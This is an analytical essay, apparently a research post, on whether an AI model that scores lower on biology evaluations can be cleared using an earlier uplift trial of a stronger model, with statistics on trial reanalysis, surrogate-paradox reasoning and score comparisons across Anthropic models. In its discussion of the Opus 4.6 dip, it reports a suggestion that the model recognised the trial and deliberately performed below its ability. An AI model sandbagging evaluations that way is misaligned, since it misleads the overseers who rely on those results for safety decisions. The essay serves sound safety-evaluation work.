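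They concentrated on molecular cloning, the only task in which the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them, then do the assembly by hand. The first step is purely computational, so a language model should be most useful there.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original trial recorded 56 of the 60 as requesting the right ones, and 12 people succeeded. On those figures, 44 people had the right materials and still failed, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

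However, the original coding was misleading because many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each participant according to the pieces they used in their last attempt. By this coding, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people were using an approach that could have worked.

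The 65 failures therefore divide differently. Seventeen people never requested materials, 31 used an approach that could not work, and 17 had a workable approach but did not complete the task. The success rate among people who could have succeeded was 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original coding.

The 41% figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate. Still, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. A gap that large would probably have been statistically significant, and readers would have taken the cloning result as evidence of uplift.

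Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts. The original paper, by Hong and colleagues, contains hints of both problems. It reported that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group, but were no better at requesting the right things.

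### How long a null result lasts

If a trial finds little uplift because the model gave wrong advice, the finding no longer holds once a model gives correct advice, even if that model is no stronger overall. A small 2026 model might score no higher on a virology test than OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, and still choose the right pieces of DNA. METR notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. High scores on such questions evidently did not prevent the mistakes that held participants back, so equal scores are weak evidence that a newer model would repeat them.

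Improvements in handling poor prompts are even easier to miss. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks and use precise technical terms. A novice may not know those terms, or may leave out details that the model needs. A new model could become much better at handling vague questions without scoring any higher on such a benchmark. The old conclusion would then appear to hold, even though novices were getting far more help.

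People can also get better at using a model that hasn't changed. METR describes a trial like this one as measuring both what a model can do and how well participants use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models identify what was going wrong. A null result that depends on users being inexperienced may stop holding as people get used to the tools.

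A developer that has the old trial's transcripts can check for some of this with little effort. It can find the steps where participants failed because of bad advice, put the same questions to the new model in the participants' own words, and have experts mark the answers. If the new model answers correctly, the developer should not rely on the old null result, whatever the benchmarks show. If it makes the same mistakes, the developer has a much better case for carrying the result forward than benchmark scores alone would provide.

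### The case that hands-on skill was the barrier

The competing explanation is that novices failed because they lacked practical skill that written advice cannot supply. If so, even a much better model would give them little more help, and the null result might apply to stronger models as well as weaker ones. Ordinarily, ruling out uplift from one model does not rule it out for stronger ones. This explanation would be very convenient for a developer, so the evidence for it deserves close scrutiny.

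Of the 29 people in the AI group who had a workable approach to cloning, 17 failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach skills such as sterile technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

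Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this is another non-significant result with a wide interval. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, with a range of 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use might have helped a good deal. The comparison was also not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. The result therefore does not establish that something other than access to advice was holding people back.

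Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill, not knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people. In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task involving harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the study settles very little, but its result leans against the view that AI cannot help people with practical work.

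The pattern across tasks in the larger trial also fits this explanation poorly. The AI group's biggest gain in percentage points was in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group gained nothing in cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing sequences. If hands-on skill were the only barrier, the models should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

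Basic laboratory skill may not be much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a novice can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The internet group's results fit the estimate for manual techniques, since more than half the group managed cell culture within eight weeks without a teacher. But Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, and one of them co-wrote the reanalysis, so the paper and the reanalysis are not independent.

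For cloning, bad advice now looks like at least as large an obstacle as poor technique. The main obstacle to virus production is less clear. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at it, and the recoded cloning figures do not show why the rest failed, so the obstacle may well have been practical skill. Even so, a developer could not safely extend the null result to stronger models, because the trial lasted only eight weeks and someone with a serious purpose could keep practising for a year.

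## The assumption that a model with lower scores gives less help

At best, a trial rules out concerning uplift for the model its participants used. To apply the result to a model that wasn't in the trial, a developer has to assume something about how test scores relate to the help people get. That assumption is easy to miss when a system card gives the whole argument in one sentence.

### The argument in five premises

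Let U(m, c) be the uplift that model m gives in conditions c, which cover who the users are, what tools they have and how long they work. Let S(m) be the list of the model's scores on automated evaluations, and let T be the level of concern, written as L in the calculations above. Call the reference model r and the new model n. The trial took place in conditions c₀, and people will use the new model in conditions c₁. The bridging argument then needs five premises:

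1. The trial showed that U(r, c₀) ≤ T.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant test, so S(n) ≤ S(r).
3. In the trial's conditions, uplift depends on the model only through its scores, so U(m, c₀) = g(S(m)) for some function g.
4. The function g never falls when a score rises.
5. The conditions of use have not become more favourable, so U(n, c₁) ≤ U(n, c₀).

Together they give

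U(n, c₁) ≤ U(n, c₀) = g(S(n)) ≤ g(S(r)) = U(r, c₀) ≤ T.

The argument is valid, so if a new model turns out to be dangerous, at least one premise must be false. Each premise rules out a different kind of failure.

Premise 1 excludes inconclusive trials. It also requires the uplift and the level of concern to refer to the same task, because a model's uplift can differ greatly between tasks. Anthropic found an uplift ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 in a trial on writing a virology protocol. For Anthropic's trial of the same model on acquiring bioweapons, *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary, gives a ratio of 2.53.

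Premise 2 excludes mixed results, which are common. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was stronger overall than Claude Opus 4.6 but did worse on one automated test, which concerned DNA order screening. If Anthropic had tested only Mythos Preview with people, it could not strictly have carried the result over to Opus 4.6.

Under Premise 3, two models with the same scores cannot give different amounts of help. But one might explain its answers more clearly or cope better with badly written prompts. Expert graders found that Mythos Preview tended to elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. A later model that pointed out the mistake would be much more useful to someone with a bad plan, but a multiple-choice test would probably not detect the difference.

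Premise 4 excludes cases in which a better-scoring model helps people less, perhaps because its answers assume more expertise than its users have. Such cases matter in a bridging argument because the reference model has the higher scores. If it helped people unusually little, a lower-scoring model could help them more.

Premise 5 excludes changes outside the model, such as better tools or more practised users.

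Premises 3 and 4 together make up the monotonicity assumption, that a model with equal or lower scores gives equal or less uplift. Applied in both directions, it implies that two models with equal scores give exactly equal uplift. For that to be true, the tests would have to capture everything about a model that affects how much it helps.

A developer could make this assumption more plausible by adding tests, but premise 2 then becomes harder to meet. Suppose two models are equally capable and chance decides which scores higher on each test. With ten independent tests, the new model would score lower on all of them only about once in 1,000 comparisons. A developer with few tests can easily show that the new model scores no higher, but those tests are unlikely to capture everything that matters. In practice, developers with many tests have to tolerate small increases on some of them, so the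 strict argument no longer applies.

### How much margin an imperfect link needs

Nobody should expect scores to determine uplift exactly. A more realistic premise is that they determine it roughly. Hold the conditions fixed, and suppose that

U(m) = g(S(m)) + e(m),

where e(m) is the part of a model's uplift that its scores miss, and is never larger than d in either direction. Then

U(n) ≤ g(S(n)) + d ≤ g(S(r)) + d ≤ U(r) + 2d.

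The error counts twice because it can affect both models. The reference model may have given up to d less help than its scores suggest, and the new model may give up to d more. To carry the conclusion forward, the developer therefore needs a trial in which the upper end of the confidence interval for U(r) was no more than T − 2d.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no such margin on one measure. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift ratio above 2 would be an important sign of increasing capability, and it found 1.97. That leaves 0.03 for 2d, so d could be at most 0.015. The ratio had risen by 0.15, ten times that amount, between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Even if 1.97 were exact, a developer would have had to believe that automated scores predict uplift almost perfectly before using this result to clear another model.

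The margin is wider for critical failures. Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 against a level of 1.8, and that margin of 2.5 failures allows a d of 1.25. But the margin depends heavily on where the developer sets the level. In earlier rounds of the trial, Anthropic's level was 4.5 failures, which Mythos Preview would not have cleared. Anthropic changed the level in February 2026, after consulting experts, because it thought 1.8 better represented the bottlenecks people face in carrying out a complex protocol. Opus 4.6, the model it was assessing then, averaged 6.6 failures and cleared both levels, so Anthropic did not need the change to release it. Still, a developer that carries a conclusion forward has to keep the same level or explain why it changed.

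Margin can also come from the scores. If the new model scores well below the reference model, its expected uplift is lower by some amount G = g(S(r)) − g(S(n)), and the bound becomes

U(n) ≤ U(r) − G + 2d.

When G is at least 2d, the trial needs no spare margin. This is one way to interpret the "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the EU Code of Practice, but to use it, a developer has to know both d and how much uplift a given drop in scores corresponds to.

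The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could estimate both, but there are too few trials to fit it yet. A developer that relies on a bridging argument today is guessing d. Publishing the guess would be more honest and would let others judge whether the trial left a large enough margin for it.

### When a weaker model helps more

Suppose that what people achieve with a model is the model's score multiplied by the share of its ability that they use. The reference model scores 0.57 on some task, and its users use half of its ability. The new model scores only 0.47, but its users use 70 percent.

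- Reference model: 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.285
- New model: 0.47 × 0.70 = 0.329

The new model scores ten points lower than the reference model, but its users do about 15 percent better. If people without AI score 0.20 on the same task, the uplift ratio rises from 1.43 to 1.65. If the level of concern is a ratio of 1.5, the trial correctly clears the reference model, but the bridging argument then wrongly clears the new one. This error occurs if users obtain more than about 64 percent of the new model's ability, because they then score above 0.30, which is 1.5 times the score without AI.

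Shares of this size are realistic. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to complete, some with the help of AI models and some with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But on many of the tasks, the models did much better alone than the novices did with them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253, which is 51% as high. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422, or 70%.

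The share was not always so low. On a test about working with human pathogens, assisted novices scored 0.413 and the average model 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278, higher than even the best model at 0.211. That result may overstate the novices' performance, since a few of them found the exam's questions online.

These shares differ between tasks, but the counterexample needs them to differ between models. The study can't show whether they do, because participants could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. It does show that people can leave half of a model's ability unused, which makes the counterexample possible, but not that they would ever use so much more of a weaker model's ability than of a stronger one's.

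The way a model presents its answers may also affect the share. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and that 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the lost performance probably came from participants not trusting correct answers. A new model that justified its answers more convincingly could reduce that loss even with no more knowledge of biology.

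A trial can show how much room there is for this. If people with the reference model do nearly as well as the model does alone, little of its ability goes unused. If users of the reference model above obtained 95 percent of its score, they would score 0.54, and a model that scores 0.47 could not match that even if its users obtained all of its score. In the Mythos Preview virology trial, the biologists averaged only slightly more critical failures than the model did alone, so by that measure they lost little. A conclusion from such a trial should be safer to carry forward to a weaker model than one from a trial in which people used half of the model's ability. This is another reason to include an arm in which the model works alone.

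### The surrogate paradox in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Finding out whether a treatment prolongs life can take years, so they often measure a surrogate end point, a quicker result meant to stand in for survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal case, in which the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate. The biostatistician Ross Prentice built on this idea in 1989 when he proposed criteria for testing whether a surrogate is valid. Premise 3 similarly requires that a change of model affect uplift only through automated scores.

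Surrogates can fail badly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced them, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

A treatment can improve a surrogate, and a better surrogate can improve the outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia called this a surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), and showed that it can occur even when the surrogate meets the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises a related result from VanderWeele in 2013, that a positive association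 between surrogate and outcome does not generally guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) lists four versions of the paradox. In the version relevant here, the treatment lowers the surrogate and a higher surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment also raises the outcome. For a bridging argument, the treatment is the switch from the reference model to the new one, the surrogate is the score, and the outcome is uplift. In this version, the new model gives more uplift than the reference model even though it scores lower and higher scores increase uplift.

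One possible cause of the paradox is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate, as when a new model explains things better. Another is a hidden factor that influences both the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, developers have improved their models' knowledge and their skill at talking to non-experts over the same period, so uplift would rise along with knowledge scores even if conversational skill caused much of the rise. A small new model with less knowledge but excellent conversational skill would then give more uplift than its knowledge score predicts. The paradox can also arise when a new model's overall score falls because it does worse on questions that hardly matter, while it does better at the one step where most people get stuck.

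*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox, from work by Parast and colleagues. Adapted to a switch to a lower-scoring model, they are roughly these:

- Higher scores go with higher uplift.
- The switch does not raise the scores.
- At any given score, the new model does not give more uplift than the reference model would.

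The last condition is weaker than premise 3. The developer only has to show that whatever the scores miss has not changed in a way that gives people more help, not that scores capture everything about a model that matters to users. That is more realistic to argue, and the developer knows to look for improvements in the new model that its tests would not detect.

The paradox proves only that the inference can fail, not how often it does, and many medical surrogates work well enough to be useful. A virology test may be closer to the cause of uplift than many surrogates are to the cause of survival, because it measures knowledge that people directly use when a model helps them. But there is far less evidence that test scores work as a surrogate at all. Medical researchers can measure the surrogate and the outcome in thousands of patients, whereas an AI model has a single set of scores, and only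 a handful of models have both scores and trial results.

Medical statisticians have also studied a version of the paradox that affects individuals. In 2021, Ma and colleagues derived limits on the proportion of people for whom a good result on the surrogate could hide harm. The equivalent for AI would be a new model that gives the average participant less help but a few skilled participants more. A lower average would then be poor reassurance, because a single successful group could cause a catastrophe.

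### Anthropic's trials from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic's virology protocol trial, which the company has repeated with successive models, is the closest thing to a direct test of the monotonicity assumption. The figures below are averages for the people who had access to each model, and each ratio compares those people with an internet-only group from the same trial.

| Model | Rubric score | Critical failures, out of 18 | Uplift ratio | Days allowed |
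|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 1.97 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | Not stated | 3 |

Up to Opus 4.5, each model did better than the last. But people using Opus 4.6 wrote worse protocols than people using Opus 4.5, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as an upgrade "in almost all cases". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls the measured uplift "notably non-monotonic".

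Uplift may not have fallen, however. The assisted group's work got worse, but uplift also depends on how well the control group did. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the assisted score rose by a third, but the ratio between the two groups' scores rose by only 8 percent because the control group also did better with four days than with two. Both groups in the Opus 4.6 trial had three days. If the shorter schedule lowered both groups' scores, the ratio could have stayed the same or risen.

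The result is also not a strict counterexample to the monotonicity assumption, because the automated scores were mixed. Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on a test of creative biology (0.603 against 0.524) and marginally higher on the multiple-choice virology test (0.483 against 0.477). It scored lower on the first of the two long virology tasks (0.79 against 0.845) and about the same on the second. Neither model scored at or below the other on every test, so the assumption doesn't imply that either one should help people more.

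Suppose Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 with people first and then wanted to clear Opus 4.5 without a trial. Opus 4.5 has a very slightly lower plain average on those four tests, so a developer that compared averages would have cleared it, even though its users wrote better protocols than Opus 4.6's users. The rule that *every* score must be no higher would have prevented this, because Opus 4.5 scored higher on the long virology task. That task and its companion are the two tests most like the trial. This example is a good argument for applying the rule strictly, at least to the tests closest to the dangerous task.

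There are three main explanations of the dip:

- **Chance.** Anterola and colleagues note that these are small samples reported without confidence intervals. With ten people in each group, a gap of one critical failure would be statistically significant only if the counts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 or less. The best Opus 4.6 protocol had two critical failures and the group's average was 6.6, which is impossible unless that group's standard deviation was at least 1.6. So the gap was not significant. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.5 also fell by 0.06 between one system card and the next, a revision two-thirds as large as the dip in scores.
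- **Conditions.** The Opus 4.5 group's extra day is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Anthropic later added that everyone in both trials had 16 hours to do the work, so the extra day gave people more time between sessions but no more working time.
- **Evaluation awareness.** Recent models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial and performed below its real ability.

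Chance seems the most likely of these, and I would not take the dip as evidence that better models help people less.

Each explanation weakens the bridging argument, though. If chance produced the gap, the trial's estimate of uplift is imprecise and its upper bound is higher than the average suggests. If an extra day between sessions made the difference, small changes in conditions can affect the result. If Opus 4.6 held back, the trial understated its uplift, and a developer should not use the result to clear any model.

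There was no sign of a dip in a second trial. Anthropic asked molecular biologists with PhDs to write reports on novel biological workflows, and those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 had scored clearly higher on the automated creative biology test. The trial was small, so this is weak evidence that the two models were equally helpful, but it suggests that a higher score on a related test need not produce a visible rise in uplift.

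### The case for trusting lower scores

Defenders of the bridging argument can reply that the abilities of one developer's models mostly improve together. A model that knows more virology usually also writes more clearly, uses tools better and makes fewer mistakes, so a lower score on one test is a sign of lower general ability. The protocol trials largely fit this. When Mythos Preview is compared along with the four models in the table, people with the newer model made fewer critical errors in nine of the ten pairs. The exception is Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

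Models from one developer may also share qualities that scores don't measure. If all of a company's models explain laboratory work badly, then both the reference model and the new one give less help than their scores suggest, and the two errors largely cancel. Suppose the errors e(r) and e(n) each have a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation is ρ. Their difference then has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41σ with no correlation and 0.63σ with a correlation of 0.8, so the developer needs less than half the margin it would need if the errors were uncorrelated. The errors would cancel less in a comparison between two companies' models, or between models that one company trained in very different ways.

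This is a good defence when the models are far apart in general ability. It is much weaker when they are close, because a difference in how well people can use the models can easily outweigh a small difference in ability. The one pair that broke the pattern was also close, with the two models released less than three months apart.

The other part of the defence is that low scores are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that poor benchmark results are a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while good results are highly ambiguous. Anthropic similarly expects models that do poorly on its creative biology test to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but does not know what score should count as a pass. The reasoning is that a model needs the relevant knowledge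 to give help, but having it is not enough, because people may fail to use it.

That supports a ceiling on uplift. In the earlier example, if assisted work only becomes worrying at a score of 0.30, a model that scores 0.20 alone is safe even if its users make full use of its abilities. People can exceed the ceiling by adding their own knowledge or combining several models, as the novices may have done on Humanity's Last Exam. But the argument is strong for a model with very low scores, and it can be made without a trial or a reference model.

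Most bridging arguments concern a new model whose scores are high but no higher than the reference model's. The ceiling doesn't help there, because a model that scores 0.47 could in principle bring its users well past 0.30. The only reason to think it won't is that people with a stronger model didn't get that far. By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated benchmarks for the higher biological threshold largely saturated, and said they no longer gave a meaningful signal for ruling out that a model had reached it. For models at that level, a developer can't appeal to low scores and has to rely on the margin that the earlier trial left.

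## Comparing the scores of the two models

A bridging argument requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on any relevant test. This is hard to establish, because scores are noisy and a model that is weaker overall can still score higher on a test or two. The developer should choose its tests and then set the largest score increase it will accept before it runs both models under the same settings. It also needs to estimate how uncertain each score difference is and have a rule for mixed results.

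Anthropic made such a comparison for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026 without a new uplift trial. The reference model was Mythos Preview. Anthropic published these scores:

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Sequence design | 0.88 | 0.90 | Lower |
| | Protocol design | 0.87 | 0.90 | Lower |
| | End-to-end | 0.77 | 0.81 | Lower |
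| Long virology task 2 | Sequence design | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
| | Protocol design | 0.89 | 0.94 | Lower |
| | End-to-end | 0.89 | 0.94 | Lower |
| Virology questions | Share correct | 0.470 | 0.574 | Lower |
| DNA order screening | Criterion 1 | 0.30 | 0.842 | Lower |
| | Criterion 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
| | Criterion 3 | 0.772 | 0.931 | Lower |
| | Criterion 4 | 0.457 | 0.088 | **Higher** |
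| | Criterion 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
| RNA sequences | Design, best | 10.06 | 11.22 | Lower |
| | Design, median | 6.84 | 8.98 | Lower |
| | Prediction, top sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 | Lower |
| | Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 | **Higher** |
| AAV prediction | No added resources | 0.798 | 0.837 | Lower |
| | With a protein language model | 0.831 | 0.844 | Lower |
| | With general protein data | 0.748 | 0.834 | Lower |
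| | With public AAV data | 0.783 | 0.827 | Lower |
| | With both datasets | 0.746 | 0.833 | Lower |

Opus 4.8 scored lower on 16 of the 21 measures, the same on three and higher on two. In the RNA test, models use a small set of measurements to predict how well other RNA sequences will work and to design new ones. The prediction scores are rank correlations, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the true ranking. In the AAV test, models predict which changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy will still let the virus package its genetic material.

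### Choosing the tests

The 21 measures come from six tests and some of them overlap, so they contain less information than 21 independent measures would. In both long virology tasks, for example, the end-to-end score equals the product of the other two scores (0.88 × 0.87 = 0.77), so it adds no information.

The tests also have to match the conclusion the developer wants to carry forward. Anthropic assigns the first 12 measures to CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and the last nine to CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It already applied CB-1 safeguards to its recent models, so the only rule-out it carried forward from Mythos Preview was for CB-2, and only the last nine measures are directly relevant to that.

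Even those nine do not closely match the evidence behind the original rule-out. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2 because of limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Experts found that the model tended towards over-engineered approaches and stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. None of the six automated tests requires a model to judge whether a plan is workable.

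The AAV test probably comes closest to testing judgement, because models had to decide how to use the data they received. Opus 4.8 scored about 0.05 worse with both datasets than with no added resources, while Mythos Preview's score never fell by more than 0.01. This is modest evidence that Opus 4.8 has weaker judgement than Mythos Preview.

The best match for a conclusion that rests on the virology protocol trial may be a test that Anthropic reported among its general life-science results. Models had to find and fix errors in molecular biology protocols, and Opus 4.8 scored 59.6% against 69.6% for Mythos Preview. The old trial's records show where participants got stuck, which can help a developer choose other tests. The developer should mark the most important tests before it has any scores.

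### Fixing the margin

Let D be the new model's score minus the reference model's score on one test, and let δ be the margin, the largest true increase that the developer will accept. If SE is the standard error of D, the developer can conclude that the new model is within the margin when

D + 1.645 × SE < δ.

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true difference. A positive δ allows a small increase. A δ of zero requires evidence that the new model is no better, and a negative δ requires evidence that it is worse by at least |δ|, which leaves a safety margin.

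Noisy data make it harder to clear a model, as in an equivalence test of a trial's result. If the check were only whether the new model scores *significantly* higher, noisy data would make it easier to clear the model.

δ should depend on how much margin the old trial left. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score on the virology questions rose by 0.091, and the average number of critical failures in users' protocols fell by 2.3. At that rate, a tolerated increase of 0.02 would correspond to a drop of about half a critical failure, which is within the margin of 2.5 failures that the Mythos Preview trial left. An increase of 0.10 would use up the whole margin. A noisy comparison of two models is far too little evidence to establish such a rate, but a developer that tries the calculation at least has to explain where its margin comes from.

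Each test needs its own margin, since a difference of 0.02 matters more on a set of questions than on an RNA design score of around 10. The developer must also set the margins before running the new model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in models' behaviour, also sets its equivalence limits in advance.

### Running both models under the same settings

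Both models should answer the same questions in the same format, with the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. The developer should also choose the reported score in the same way for both. In the RNA test, Anthropic gave every model eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Without equal settings, even a large difference in scores is hard to interpret, though equal settings do not guarantee that both models show their full ability.

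The other comparisons may have been less equal. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each automated evaluation, and the snapshots included a helpful-only version. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that by default it tested the final snapshot with safeguards, but it did not say whether the biology tests departed from this. If they followed the default, the table compares the best of several scores for Mythos Preview with a single score for Opus 4.8.

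Taking the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is partly luck. If three snapshots were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high, or roughly 0.02 on the virology questions. This bias makes the reference model look stronger than it is and the new model look safer by comparison.

A useful check is to test the reference model twice and compare the scores. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that a model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind, in which any difference must come from noise. If two runs of the reference model differ by 0.03, a developer has no good reason to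 treat a 0.02 difference between the reference model and a new model as meaningful.

### Sampling error on the virology questions

Opus 4.8 answered 47.0% of the virology questions correctly and Mythos Preview 57.4%, a difference of −0.104. Treating the questions as a random sample from all the questions that the test could have included, and the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

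SE = √[(0.470 × 0.530 + 0.574 × 0.426) / n],

where n is the number of questions. Anthropic does not give n alongside the scores. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the full test has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Anthropic describes its version as virology questions that include images, so it may have used all 322 or only the 221.

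| Number of questions | Standard error | 95% upper bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100, for comparison | 0.070 | +0.01 |
| 221, with images only | 0.047 | −0.03 |
| 322, the full test | 0.039 | −0.04 |

With either of the real question counts, a gap of ten points is enough to show that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model, though it would not quite be enough with 100 questions. Even if the reference score was 0.02 too high because Anthropic picked the best snapshot, the upper bound with 322 questions would still be about −0.02.

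The developer can do better than this with data it already has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because both tend to find the same questions hard and much of the noise cancels. The standard error is then

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on individual questions. If ρ were 0.5, the standard error for 322 questions would fall from 0.039 to 0.028 and the upper bound would move from −0.04 to −0.06.

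Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise in the score, up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging four answers per question instead of using one then halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, since this can change the score itself.

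The standard error is also larger when questions share a passage or topic, because models tend to get them right or wrong together. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If 0.039 were 40% too small, the true standard error would be 0.065 and the upper bound would be just above zero. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key probably has fewer hidden sources of error than a typical evaluation, but even this fairly clear result is sensitive to how the developer calculates the standard error.

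Comparisons are much harder when the models' scores are closer. Opus 4.7 scored 0.5 on the same questions, three points above Opus 4.8. Had Opus 4.7 been the reference model, the upper bound with 322 questions would have been about +0.03, and the developer could not have ruled out a real increase of 0.02. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model exactly as good as its reference is within a margin of 0.02, a developer would need about 7,700 questions, or about 3,900 with question-by-question comparison and a correlation of 0.5. No specialist virology test is close to that size. In practice, a developer can show "no higher" on a test like this only if the new model scores several points lower.

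### Scores at the top of the scale

Both models scored 1.00, the maximum, on sequence design in the second virology task and on two of the five screening criteria. These ties satisfy the rule that the new model must score no higher, but any possible score would have satisfied it, and the ties give no evidence about which model is better. Opus 4.8 scored lower on 16 of the other 18 measures.

A perfect score is also a less precise measure of ability than it seems. The screening test covers ten pathogens. If a model passes a criterion on all ten attempts, its true pass rate could still be as low as 74%, so the true pass rates of two models with perfect scores could differ by as much as 26 percentage points. Scores near the maximum have a milder form of the same problem. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 end to end on the second virology task, so a later model can beat it by at most 0.06.

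Developers sometimes also call a test saturated when models have passed the human baseline. Anthropic described the virology questions this way in May 2025 because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts' average. The test can no longer show that a model is below expert level, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview still get clearly different scores on it. For a bridging argument, how close the scores are to the top of the scale matters more than how far they are from the human baseline.

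Two models can score the same in an easy answer format but differently in a harder one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology questions when OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each. When SecureBio later required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer with only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its limit.

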